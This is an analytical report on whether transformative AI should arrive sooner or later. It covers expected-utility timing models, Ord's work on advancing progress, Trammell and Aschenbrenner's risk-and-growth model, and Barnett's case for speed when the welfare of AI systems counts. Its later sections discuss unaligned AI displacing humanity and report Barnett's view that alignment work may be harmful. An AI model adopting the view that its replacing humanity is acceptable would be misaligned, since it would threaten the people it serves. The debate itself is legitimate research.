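# Should transformative AI come sooner or later? Expected-utility models that compare the present world with the world after AI

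## Comparing the present world with the world after transformative AI

The timing problem for transformative AI is whether it should arrive sooner or later. A simple approach is to compare the present world with the one people can expect once the AI exists. If the world after AI is likely to have more welfare per year, an earlier arrival looks better, because each year of waiting is spent in the worse world. A later arrival looks better if that world is likely to have less. Economists and philosophers have built this comparison into mathematical models, in which the best course ranges from launching immediately to never launching, depending on the assumptions.

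In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a broader term than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can, or superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. An AI that only read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments could count as transformative if it sped up technological progress enough.

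The definition is vague. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered it misunderstood it, and according to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), it is far from obvious what a change comparable to the industrial revolution would amount to. This vagueness does limited harm to a timing model, which needs only a date after which the amount of welfare in the world changes a great deal. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses both AGI and superintelligence in the role of transformative AI, and declines to define them precisely for much the same reason. He also treats the launch as a single event, though he grants that the real process may be gradual.

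The other side of the comparison is the status quo, the world as it would continue without transformative AI, including its economic growth, its deaths and its other dangers.

Nobody knows how the world after AI would turn out, so the comparison needs a rule for handling uncertainty. The usual rule is to compare expected utilities, where an option's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walk on a day with a 60% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, while going without is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the values were instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 8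 for going without it and staying dry, and 2 for getting wet, the walker would rank the outcomes in the same order. But leaving the umbrella would now have an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it at home. Similarly, two people may agree that good AI is better than the present and that the present is better than a catastrophe, but disagree about timing because they disagree about how much better each outcome is than the next.

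The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in its part on rivals to expected utility theory, lists four challenges to the theory: infinite value, goods that can't easily be compared, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion. Imprecise probabilities are an obvious worry for AI because estimates of the danger differ enormously. Risk aversion is easier to include in a model, since a modeller can assume that extra years of life or extra consumption are worth less the more a person already has.

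Adding up welfare also requires deciding whose welfare to count. On the total view, described in the introductory article *Population Ethics*, the better outcome is the one with more total well-being, regardless of whether it goes to people alive now or to people who will exist only if things go a certain way. Person-affecting views deny that adding happy people is in itself an improvement. As the philosopher Jan Narveson put it, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* sorts these views by which people they treat as "extra". Presentism, which treats all future people as extra, is the kind that matters for timing. From here on, "the person-affecting view" means a simple version of presentism on which only the interests of people already alive count.

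Thornley opens his paper with a choice between two donations of $4,500 that shows how sharply the total view and the person-affecting view differ. One donation would save a child from malaria and add about 70 years of good life. The other would raise the probability that humanity survives the century by one in ten quadrillion. Since the surviving future might hold a hundred quadrillion lives of 70 years each, the expected gain is 700 years of life. The total view therefore favors the second donation, while the person-affecting view counts almost none of those 700 years. Both views have well-known problems. The total view implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one that flourishes, and Thornley argues that person-affecting views face problems closely related to those they were meant to avoid.

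### A model with two periods

The simplest model of the comparison has two periods, before and after AI. It is a teaching example made for this report, and its numbers are illustrative.

Welfare flows at u₀ per year in the status quo. Transformative AI arrives at date t. From then on welfare flows at g per year if AI goes well and at b per year if it goes badly. The probability that it goes badly, the catastrophe probability, is p. The account closes at a fixed end date H. Expected total welfare is then:

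V(t) = u₀ × t + [(1 − p) × g + p × b] × (H − t)

The square bracket is the expected welfare flow after AI. Pushing the arrival back by a year adds one year at u₀ and takes away one year at the rate in the bracket, so the total changes by:

u₀ − [(1 − p) × g + p × b]

This gives the sign rule, which is that an earlier arrival is better if the expected flow after AI exceeds the flow in the status quo, and a later one is better if it falls short. Neither t nor H appears in the difference, so under these assumptions every further year of delay is as good or bad as the first, and the best arrival date is either today or never.

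Setting the difference to zero gives the break-even risk, the catastrophe probability at which launching AI now and never launching it are equally good:

p* = (g − u₀) / (g − b)

If u₀ = 1, g = 5 and b = 0, good AI raises welfare to five times its present level and bad AI reduces it to zero. The break-even risk is then 80%. If the catastrophe probability is 20%, the expected flow of welfare after AI is 0.8 × 5 = 4, so each year of delay loses 3 units, as much as the present world produces in three years.

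An acceptable risk of 80% is startling, and it comes entirely from the choice of g. When b is zero, the formula becomes 1 − u₀/g. A doubling of welfare then justifies a risk of up to 50%, a fivefold gain 80%, and a fiftyfold gain 98%, so a large enough g can justify almost any gamble. A lower b reduces the acceptable risk. Extinction puts b at zero, because nobody remains to fare well or badly, but a future with more suffering than happiness would put it below zero. At b = −5, the break-even risk in the example drops to 40%. The result depends only on where u₀ lies between b and g, so adding the same amount to all three numbers, or multiplying them all by ten, does not change p*.

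The sign rule depends on three assumptions. One is that the end date stays fixed when the arrival date moves. If an earlier arrival also brings an earlier end, a possibility that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised, it might not add any years to the period after AI. Another is that the arrival date has no effect on p, so that AI launched in twenty years would be as dangerous as AI launched today.

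The remaining assumption is that everyone agrees whose welfare counts. Suppose AI multiplied the number of people by five and left each of them as well off as people are now. On the total view, welfare is the number of people times their average well-being, so g is 5 and the break-even risk is 80%. On the person-affecting view, the additional people do not count, so g is 1 and no risk is worth taking. If AI instead made the people now alive five times better off, the break-even risk would be 80% on both views.

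### When waiting makes AI safer

Many people who favour delay reject the assumption that p stays constant. They want the extra time for research that would make the AI less dangerous.

Let the catastrophe probability fall by s for each year of waiting. A year of delay still costs the gap between the expected flow after AI and the flow in the status quo. In return it lowers the chance of catastrophe, and avoiding a catastrophe is worth g − b in every year that remains. Another year of delay is worthwhile if:

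s × (g − b) × (H − t) > [(1 − p) × g + p × b] − u₀

The number of years remaining multiplies only the left side. In the example, the gap on the right is 3 and g − b is 5. With 1,000 years remaining, waiting is right if s exceeds 3/5,000, or 0.06 percentage points a year. With 40 years remaining, s has to exceed 3/200, or 1.5 percentage points a year. So waiting can be right even when the expected flow after AI is four times the present flow, which is a clear case for hurrying under the sign rule.

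The two horizons correspond loosely to the two moral views. The total view counts everyone who will live for as long as civilisation lasts, so 1,000 years is if anything too short. The 40-year horizon fits the view that counts only people alive today, because Bostrom assumes that 40 years is their average remaining life expectancy in a world without superintelligence. That fit is rough, since AI that goes well might let them live much longer. Still, the difference in horizons explains a good deal of the disagreement about pace. A reduction in risk that is too small to matter to someone who counts only the living can matter a great deal to someone who counts all later generations, through the same multiplication that made the second donation in Thornley's example so productive.

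Delay eventually stops being worthwhile. As the danger falls, there is less of it left to remove, fewer years remain to enjoy the improvement, and the prospect the world is postponing gets better. Suppose the probability of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, a 10% rate of safety progress. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) uses the same rate for illustration, but the rate is assumed rather than measured. The totals for this example are as follows.

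| Years of delay | Catastrophe probability at launch | Expected welfare over 40 years | Expected welfare over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 160.0 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 16.2% | 161.2 | 4,184 |
| 10 | 7.0% | 149.5 | 4,615 |
| 31 | 0.8% | 75.7 | 4,839 |
| 100 | under 0.001% | 40.0 (AI never arrives) | 4,600 |

The best delay is two years over a 40-year horizon and 31 years over a 1,000-year horizon. Over 40 years, the best delay adds only 1.2 units to a total of 160, less than 1%, so waiting a year more or less hardly matters, though waiting ten years lowers the total considerably. Over 1,000 years, the best delay raises the total by about a fifth, and even waiting a century, which is far too long, is better than launching immediately.

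### The dangers of staying put

Bostrom objects to treating the status quo as a safe place to wait, as the discussion so far has done. He is responding in part to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. He replies that everyone now alive is also on course to die if nobody builds it. He estimates that disease, ageing and other misfortunes cause 170,000 deaths a day. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2025), which draws on United Nations data, gives a similar figure of 172,975 a day, or about 63 million in 2025.

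Other writers had likened developing AI to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to bypass surgery, because a heart patient who declines the operation still faces a small daily risk of death that adds up, while someone who declines to play roulette is unharmed. The surgery analogy rightly includes the risk of going without AI, but it doesn't establish the odds of surviving the operation, and Yudkowsky and Soares think those odds are terrible. If the probability of catastrophe is 95%, the expected flow after AI in the example is 0.25, a quarter of the present flow. Someone who shares their pessimism can therefore accept that 170,000 people die each day and still oppose developing AI.

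How ordinary deaths affect the calculation depends on the moral view. On the total view, each death is a loss, but the same Statistics Times count puts births at 362,737 a day, more than twice the number of deaths, so humanity's welfare flow need not shrink while the world waits. On the person-affecting view, only the welfare of people alive today counts, and that flow shrinks as they die. A constant u₀ therefore makes delay look better than it is on this view, because some of these people will die before the launch.

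More is at stake on the total view when the danger is to humanity as a whole, as with nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Binder assumes, again for illustration, a background risk of human extinction of 0.1% a year. If AI's arrival would end this risk, then in the example with 1,000 years remaining, each year of delay carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything that would have come after AI, which is worth 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 units. This adds an expected loss of 4 units to the existing gap of 3, for a total of 7 per year of delay, and the yearly fall in p that would justify delay rises from 0.06 to 0.14 percentage points. With 40 years remaining, the same background risk adds only 0.16 units to the expected loss, and the required fall rises only from 1.5 to about 1.6 percentage points.

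Even the higher figure of 0.14 points is a modest requirement, so a background risk of this size does not defeat the case for waiting on the long horizon. But it more than doubles the safety gain that each year of delay must bring to be worthwhile. Bostrom expects background risk to grow as other powerful technologies appear, which would raise the requirement further. The increase depends on whether AI would remove these dangers. If they would continue at the same level after AI arrives, humanity faces them either way, and they no longer count against delay.

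### Now or never, now or later

The break-even risk determines whether to launch AI now or never, but not whether to launch now or later. Bostrom calculates that an immediate launch would lengthen the remaining life expectancy of people alive today if the risk of annihilation is below 97%. This figure comes from what he calls a go/no-go model, in which waiting is not an option. He considers timing separately because waiting may be better still, just as a patient who ought to have an operation may do well to wait for a more skilful surgeon. In a preface to the online forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he also cautions that the best date all things considered would depend on important factors that the paper leaves out, including the interests of future generations.

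In the example with 1,000 years remaining and no background risk, launching now can be much better than never launching but still worse than waiting. At a catastrophe probability of 20%, launching now yields 4,000 units and never launching yields 1,000. With safety progress of 10% a year, launching after 31 years yields 4,839. A risk far below break-even is therefore a good reason to build the AI at some point, but it is not by itself a reason to build it soon.

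The opposite mistake is to treat a reason against launching today as a reason for a permanent ban. If the same example starts with a catastrophe probability of 90%, launching immediately would halve the expected welfare flow, so never launching would be better. After two years of the same safety progress, the probability falls to 73%, below the break-even risk of 80%. Launching is then better than never launching, though waiting longer is better still. Yudkowsky and Soares may themselves oppose launching now without wanting a permanent ban. The treaty they propose has no end date, but on Bostrom's reading they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after some very long delay.

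## Toby Ord on whether earlier progress also brings an earlier end

The two-period model assumes that the end date H stays the same when AI arrives sooner. Toby Ord thinks this assumption can decide whether hurrying is good or bad. His essay for the research organisation Forethought, *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), is about progress in general, of which transformative AI would be an unusually large piece. He begins with a standard argument that progress has tended to make lives longer, freer and more prosperous, so a burst of it that put civilisation a year ahead would leave people better off in every later year. But humanity will one day end, and the burst might bring that end forward too.

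Ord sets out the mathematics in a companion chapter, *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He draws the future as a curve whose height is the value humanity produces per year, so the area under the curve from today until the end is the value of the whole future. Value can mean happiness minus suffering, or something broader that includes knowledge and art, as long as it makes sense to add it up over time. That requirement allows the total view and some person-affecting views, but it rules out judging the future by the average well-being of everyone who will ever live. Ord applies no discount rate, so a good year counts equally whenever it comes.

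### Advancements and speed-ups

Ord distinguishes advancements from speed-ups, which people often confuse when they talk about faster progress. An advancement of one year means that humanity reaches every later stage one year earlier. A speed-up puts humanity further ahead of schedule as time passes. With a permanent 1% speed-up, humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010.

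Transformative AI might accelerate everything that follows, but if someone else would have launched much the same AI a year later, launching it a year sooner only brings that acceleration forward. Ord says something similar about farming, which began independently in at least five parts of the world. Farming sped up history, but a people who took it up early probably only brought the change forward. The choice between launching now and launching later is therefore mostly about advancements, whereas launching now instead of never could be a true speed-up.

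### What a year's head start gains and loses

In an invented example, humanity has only five years left and produces 1, 2, 4, 7 and 10 units of value in successive years. The table shows how a one-year advancement changes these numbers.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advancement | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 24 |
| Advancement, end date fixed | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 33 |
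| Advancement, end comes a year earlier | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | none | 23 |

If an asteroid will strike after year 5 whatever humanity does, the advancement leaves an extra year at the end. The second row assumes that this year would also be worth 10, so humanity swaps a year worth 1 for a year worth 10, a gain of 9. If the end instead follows from progress itself, say from a weapon that humanity invents at the close of its best year, then the end also comes a year sooner. Nothing replaces the skipped year, and the total falls by 1. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

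The same reasoning works for a curve of any shape. Let v(0) be the value per year now, v(τ) the value per year at the end, and d the length of the advancement in years. Everything between the first slice and the last appears in both futures and cancels out, which leaves:

Fixed end: change in total value ≈ [v(τ) − v(0)] × d

Moving end: change in total value ≈ −v(0) × d

These are approximations because each slice is treated as a rectangle, but they are good ones for small shifts. Ord calculates that if the value per year changes by less than 5% annually, the error in each slice is under 5% for advancements of up to a year.

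The second formula doesn't contain v(τ). If every year after the first were worth ten times as much, the yearly values would be 1, 20, 40, 70 and 100. The advancement would then gain 99 instead of 9 with a fixed end, but would still lose 1 with a moving end.

Each year in the third row is better than the same year in the first row, and the average over the years people live rises from 4.8 to 5.75. The loss appears because Ord counts the missing fifth year as zero. Someone who cares about the quality of the years and not their number could reject that and say the people in the third row are better off, but on the total view the missing year is a loss.

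### What becomes of the sign rule

The sign rule from the two-period model is Ord's fixed-end formula applied to the launch of AI. Suppose instead that the period after AI lasts L years whenever it begins. With G for the expected flow after AI, expected total welfare becomes:

V(t) = u₀ × t + G × L

In this case, launching a year sooner loses a year of the present flow, u₀, and gains nothing, because G × L is the same for every launch date. Whether launching sooner is better therefore depends only on the sign of u₀. If life today is worth having, launching sooner is worse, however good the world after AI turns out to be.

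Part of this was in the model from the start. Extinction at launch is the plainest case of an end that moves with progress, and setting b to zero covers it. Ord's argument extends the worry to AI that goes well, since a flourishing civilisation might still run through its resources, or invent something deadlier, a set number of years after AI arrives. Let m be the chance of that, given that AI goes well. The gain from launching a year sooner is then:

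(1 − p) × (1 − m) × g − u₀

With the earlier numbers (p = 20%, g = 5, u₀ = 1), this is positive as long as m is below 75%. If good AI multiplied welfare by fifty, that threshold would rise to 97.5%. So the prospect of an earlier end defeats the case for speed only when people are fairly sure that faster progress would bring it, or when the later world is not much better than this one.

In the Forethought essay, Ord divides the ways humanity could end into two groups. The sun burning out, a supervolcano and an asteroid strike would come at the same time however fast humanity advanced. Nuclear war, exhausted resources and a slow decline into bureaucracy or decadence would plausibly come sooner if progress did. He declines to estimate which group is likelier, and he stresses that he is not arguing that advancing progress is bad. He objects that historians and economists have built a detailed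 case that progress improves lives without asking whether it also shortens humanity's future, a question that can't be answered from the historical record.

The formulas also apply to delays, with the signs reversed. If the end moves too, a year's delay adds a year of life at the present level, even if nobody uses that year for safety research. Taken at face value, this would favour postponing AI for ever, which can't be right if the present world has dangers of its own.

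### Why a longer future does not help

The length of the future appears in neither formula, though a permanent head start might seem to be worth more if humanity has longer to enjoy it. If welfare climbs to a plateau of 10 and stays there, being a year ahead gains 9 units whether the plateau lasts a thousand years or a billion. Being ahead makes no difference during nearly all of that time, because every year on the plateau is equally good.

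Raising the chance that humanity survives is different, because the benefit grows with the value of the whole future. Ord gives the example of a civilisation with an 80% chance of surviving a near-term danger. Raising that to 81% multiplies the expected value of its future by 81/80, a gain of 1.25%. If humanity could last a million years, mostly on a high plateau, he finds that advancing progress by one year is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. The two-period model's condition for waiting gives a similar result: with a million years remaining and a gap of 3 units, a year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.6 in a million.

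Ord thinks the improvement in survival looks far easier to achieve, since moving all of civilisation forward by a year might take something like a year's work from everyone alive. AI may be an exception, because if it speeds up every other field, a few companies could move civilisation forward by a year. That would make the advancement easier to achieve without increasing its value.

Ord recommends that we stop treating progress as one quantity and advance some kinds relative to others. Defensive technologies and collective wisdom might lower the risk of catastrophe, and moral progress might leave the future with better values. An awkward corollary is that if advancing everything together is bad while advancing certain parts is good, advancing only the remaining parts must be worse than advancing everything. Ord accepts that this could mean delaying technological, economic and scientific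 progress.

### Doubts about the argument

The moving-end result holds only if the present has positive value. Someone who believes that the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs the good in human lives will think v(0) is negative, so for them skipping a year of the present is a gain even if the end comes sooner. If v(0) is −1, a one-year advancement with a moving end adds 1 unit of value. Ord's formula allows for this, but few advocates of faster progress would want to rely on it.

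Another doubt is whether anyone can advance everything at once. Real policies speed up particular technologies, and advancing chip design by a year doesn't advance international law by the same amount. Ord treats the uniform shift as an idealisation, and his own recommendation relies on progress being uneven. But this unevenness somewhat weakens the case for wanting AI sooner, because its supporters can't appeal to the general record of progress if they are advancing one risky part of it.

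Ord also considers a head start that fades before civilisation ends. For example, AI might arrive a year early and humanity might reach its plateau a year early, while the events that finally end civilisation keep their original dates. The change in value is then the flow of value when the head start disappears, minus the flow today, multiplied by the length of the head start. It no longer matters whether the end is fixed or moves, because the head start has gone before the end comes. This is probably the best way to recover the sign rule for someone who doubts that a launch date this century could affect how humanity ends in a million years, but it doesn't help if the end comes soon after AI.

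Economists often avoid the problem by discounting later welfare. If the end also moves forward, the advancement lowers the undiscounted total for the five-year future in the table from 24 to 23. At a discount rate of 10% a year, however, it raises the total from 18.2 to 18.9, because the good years come sooner. Ord thinks this makes the case for progress rest on mere impatience, or as he puts it, "robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

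Ord's argument doesn't count against the claim that progress is better than permanent stagnation. A society that stops advancing may start to decline, and Ord grants that it could be right to protect progress even if it eventually brings about humanity's end. This is a reason to continue progress, but it leaves open whether to speed it up.

### Getting through a dangerous period faster

Ord also concedes that an advancement could be worthwhile, even if it also brought the end forward, if it skipped the risk humanity would have run during the skipped year. Let r be the chance of extinction that the world avoids by skipping a year. Skipping the year then loses v(0) but gains r times the expected value of the remaining future. If r is 0.1%, skipping the year is better when that future is worth more than 1,000 years at the present level. A longer future therefore makes this kind of advancement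 more valuable, which was not true of an advancement that doesn't avoid this risk.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) develop this idea into an economic model. They argue that earlier work compared growth with a standstill and assumed the standstill was perfectly safe. If dangerous technology already exists, standing still is dangerous too, and the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

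Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with what they call state risk, the danger per year of being at a given level of technology. In an earlier version of their paper (2024), they add up this yearly danger over all future years to get the cumulative risk, X. The probability that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe is e^(−X). Each level of technology contributes its yearly danger multiplied by the time humanity spends there, so moving faster reduces the contribution. If a dangerous stage carries a risk of 0.2% a year, spending 50 years in it gives X = 0.1 and a 90.5% chance of avoiding catastrophe during that stage. Spending only 25 years in it raises the chance to 95.1%.

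The yearly risk of catastrophe may still rise at first, because humanity reaches the riskier levels of technology sooner. People living through an acceleration could see that rise and conclude that accelerating was a mistake, even though the total risk was falling. But if progress stopped completely, the yearly risk would stay the same, and catastrophe would become certain given enough time. Even returning to the technology of 1924 would help little, on their account, because humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

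All this assumes that the danger eventually falls towards zero. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner count a temporary acceleration as harmless because it can't raise a probability of 100%. By Ord's measure, it could do great harm. A world with a constant risk of 0.1% a year lasts 1,000 years on average, and one with 0.5% lasts 200. Rushing from the first to the second leaves the probability of eventual catastrophe unchanged but shortens the world's expected lifespan by 800 years. The 2024 version acknowledges that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in such cases.

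"Existential Risk and Growth" argues that the danger should eventually fall because richer societies will pay more for safety. In its model, a planner can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. While people are poor, extra consumption is valuable, so the planner accepts new dangers. As people grow rich, extra consumption adds little to their lives, and their lives become worth more to protect. The danger therefore rises and then falls, a pattern the paper calls an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with pollution that worsens and then improves as a country develops. Long-term survival is possible in this model only if the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1.

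With a curvature of 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a present hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead raises that by about 0.7 percentage points. This gain is small for such a large acceleration, and it depends on parameters chosen partly to make the curve easy to see. The jump would also immediately raise the yearly hazard from 0.1% to about 0.12%. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) note that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. The person-affecting view gives such a reason, because people alive today would face the early rise in danger and few of them would live to see the safe centuries.

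### Risk that comes with each new step

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the term "transition risk" for a different kind of danger, which comes from the act of developing something new. One of their examples in the slides is building an AI whose effect is unknown but immediate. If each invention carries a risk, like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, inventing faster doesn't change the odds of surviving a given number of inventions.

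The paper puts both kinds of risk into one formula, in which the yearly danger is proportional to the pace of development raised to a power ζ. Since going faster also shortens the time a given stretch of development takes, doubling the pace multiplies the risk of that stretch by 2^(ζ−1). When ζ is 0, the danger is pure state risk, and doubling the pace halves the risk of the stretch. When ζ is 1, the pace has no direct effect on that risk, and acceleration brings the same risk sooner, as in Ord's moving-end case. If experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, so that ζ is 2, doubling the pace doubles the risk. But a planner who expects faster growth has a more valuable future to protect and may spend more on safety now, so acceleration can sometimes lower the risk even when ζ is above 1.

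If both kinds of risk are present, the safest pace lies between stopping and going as fast as possible. In an invented example, a given amount of technological progress takes 50 years at today's pace, with a state risk of 0.1% a year and a total transition risk of 20% that grows in proportion to the pace. Cumulative risk is then 5% + 20% = 25%. At half the pace it is 10% + 10% = 20%, which is the minimum. At a quarter of the pace it is back to 25%. The safest pace can therefore be well below the present one, though a smaller transition risk would make it faster.

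Readers of the paper can easily miss this. Web Smith, in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), reads the December 2025 version as refuting calls to pause technology. Yet according to a passage he quotes from it, faster growth raises transition risk when crowded experiments are disproportionately dangerous. The result that catastrophe is certain also assumes a permanent standstill. A one-year halt at a state risk of 0.1% adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk, which even a modest improvement in safety could offset.

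The model's case for speed is weakest when only some technologies accelerate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the yearly danger is the level of technology multiplied by 1/(1 + t)², a factor that represents safeguards improving over time regardless of how fast technology grows. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the same safeguards no longer reduce the yearly danger quickly enough, so cumulative risk is infinite and survival is impossible.

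In the two-period model, the catastrophe probability p is a transition risk, which the world runs once, when transformative AI is launched. The background risk of war or pandemics is a state risk. If p falls because safety researchers have had more years to work, an earlier launch gives them less time and makes p higher.

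## Matthew Barnett's case for speed when the welfare of AI systems counts

The two-period model gives human extinction a value of zero. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI risk who co-founded an AI startup, thinks this is wrong when AI is the cause. An asteroid that wiped out all complex life would leave nobody behind, but AI systems that replaced humans might build their own civilisation. If their lives were good, the world could hold a great deal of welfare without any humans.

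Barnett writes mostly for effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of them want to delay AI. In February 2024, he asked on *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (2020), his running page of short posts, why so few of them had explored the case for speeding it up. Two months later, he set out the moral question at length in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). He uses "unaligned" to describe AI systems that do not share human preferences.

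### The argument, premise by premise

1. On the total view, welfare counts equally whoever has it, whether human or machine.
2. If AI killed or displaced humanity, the AI systems would probably go on to build an advanced civilisation.
3. Those systems may well have welfare of their own, because they may be conscious or have preferences that matter morally.
4. Human extinction through AI therefore need not leave a world of zero value.
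5. The usual case for delay assumes that it would, so it needs a further premise.

The usual argument, such as Ord's, is that slightly reducing the risk of extinction matters more than starting a good future earlier. Barnett accepts this reasoning for asteroids, but he thinks that applying it to AI confuses the end of all civilisation with the replacement of one kind of civilisation by another.

Like Barnett, Bradley and Saad (2025) think AI systems could matter morally. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, they count the mistreatment of AI systems that merit moral consideration as one of two dangers that developers should avoid, alongside unaligned systems that threaten humanity. Barnett goes further by giving unaligned systems the same moral standing. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he imagines a civilisation of conscious machines that enjoy making paperclips.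 They get satisfaction from achieving their goal, as a human does from getting a luxury wristwatch, even though both goals sound pointless. For utilitarians who count satisfied preferences instead of pleasant experiences, it may not even matter whether the machines are conscious.

The total view also tends to favour large populations. Human population growth has slowed, while AI systems could become extremely numerous, so Barnett describes faster AI as a kind of "population accelerationism". He thinks that if alignment produced a small human population with very high incomes, a much larger population of poorer AI systems could be the better outcome.

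### A bad outcome worth more than zero

In the earlier example of the two-period model, 1,000 years remain, u₀ is 1, g is 5, and the catastrophe probability starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year. Counting the welfare of AI systems changes only b, the welfare per year if AI replaces humanity.

| Welfare per year after replacement (b) | Break-even risk | Gain from cutting the catastrophe probability by one percentage point | Best delay | Gain from the best delay over launching now |
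|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50 | 31 years | 839 |
| 1 | 100% | 40 | 29 years | 647 |
| 2.5 | none | 25 | 24 years | 365 |
| 4 | none | 10 | 16 years | 100 |
| 5 | none | 0 | 0 years | 0 |

The break-even risk rises with b. Once b exceeds 1, being replaced by AI is better than the status quo on the total view, so launching is better than never launching at any probability of catastrophe. Safety work also becomes less valuable as b rises. When b is 4, reducing risk by one percentage point gains only a fifth as much as when b is zero.

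But the best delay shrinks slowly as the welfare of the AI successors rises. If they have half the welfare of the good outcome, the best delay is still 24 years, and launching immediately becomes best only when b is above about 4.8, or 96% of g. So to defeat the case for waiting on the total view, Barnett must show that a world run by AI successors would be worth nearly as much as the good outcome, or more. The longer the future, the smaller the shortfall needed to justify some delay. With a million years remaining, 0.004% is enough.

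If b were 6, replacement would be better than the good outcome, so research that lowered p would make the future worse. Barnett thought there was a more than 30% chance, and perhaps more than 40%, that alignment work is harmful on the total view.

### Two premises that would rescue the case for delay

Barnett grants that a utilitarian can consistently favour delay. They could argue, for example, that unaligned AI systems would have no morally relevant experience, which returns b to zero, or that unaligned AI would lead to immense suffering, which could put b below zero.

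Barnett thinks advocates of delay seldom defend either premise. He had seen little writing in the effective altruism movement arguing that AI systems won't be conscious, which would be odd if that were the main reason for its concern with safety. He suspects the movement has produced more arguments for the opposite conclusion, because many of its members are functionalists, who think consciousness depends on how a mind processes information and not on what it is made of. He calls negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to preventing suffering, a plausible reason to obstruct AI, but doubts that many in the movement accept it.

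This criticism is about what people have argued, and it doesn't show that the missing premises are false. An advocate of delay who has never written about machine consciousness might still be right that unaligned AI would lack it. Barnett appropriately concludes only that the value of delay is unclear on the total view.

### Three moral perspectives

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* compares three views about what matters. The first combines the total view with concern for the very long run. On this view, Barnett considers alignment work plausibly neutral, with considerations on both sides, and the same uncertainty applies to delaying AI for the sake of alignment.

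He calls the second view human species preservationism. On this view, the continued existence of the human species matters over and above the lives of individual people and the total amount of welfare. Alignment is then clearly good, and so is delay if AI poses any real danger to the species. Barnett rejects this view as speciesist. He objects that it could justify postponing a cure for ageing by 100 years, and so letting billions of people die, to lower the probability of human extinction by one percentage point.

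The third view, near-termism, gives priority to people who are alive now or will be soon, and corresponds roughly to the person-affecting view. Alignment is clearly good for these people, because they want AI to share their preferences. Barnett thinks delaying AI probably isn't good for them unless AI carries at least a one-in-three chance of extinction or something similarly bad. He relies on a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which the answer depends heavily on the curvature of utility and on whether AI lengthens lives.

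The welfare of AI successors does not affect this third verdict. On the person-affecting view, people who die in a catastrophe gain nothing from the happiness of the machines that replace them, so b stays at zero and the case for speed depends entirely on how large g is for the living. Barnett therefore argues separately that the total view gives no clear reason to wait and that the living have a clear reason to hurry. He cares about both considerations, and bases his conclusion on the second argument because it is clearer.

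Barnett illustrated the second argument in an exchange with a reader who had once called even a small extinction risk alarming. In his example, AI carries a 2% risk of extinction, and a ten-year pause would halve it. About 68 million people would die in each year of the pause, for a total of 680 million, or 8.3% of the world's population. For the average person alive today, the pause would then remove a 1% chance of death from AI and add an 8.3% chance of death from other causes. This assumes that AI would have saved everyone who died during those ten years, which is very generous. But even if AI would have saved only a quarter of them, the pause would still cause more deaths among people alive today than it prevented. The reader agreed that pausing would be bad if it lowered the risk by less than about one percentage point a year and if future people counted for nothing, but he rejected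 both conditions.

### Whether humans would make better use of the future

A common reply is that humans would pursue more valuable ends than AI systems with random values. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Barnett quotes, thinks that people who welcome any AI descendants are picturing them as children. He suggests it would be just as accurate to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising profit.

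In the comments under Barnett's 2024 essay, another alignment researcher made a similar point with a toy model. In it, a million possible values are compatible with human moral concepts, and humanity holds a thousand of them, including the researcher's own. A future that gives equal weight to all human values therefore gives his a weight of 1 in 1,000. If unaligned AI systems hold a random selection from the million, the expected weight of his values falls to 1 in 1,000,000. Anyone who already has some influence on the future, such as the minority of humans who are utilitarians, should therefore be reluctant to replace the current values with a random selection.

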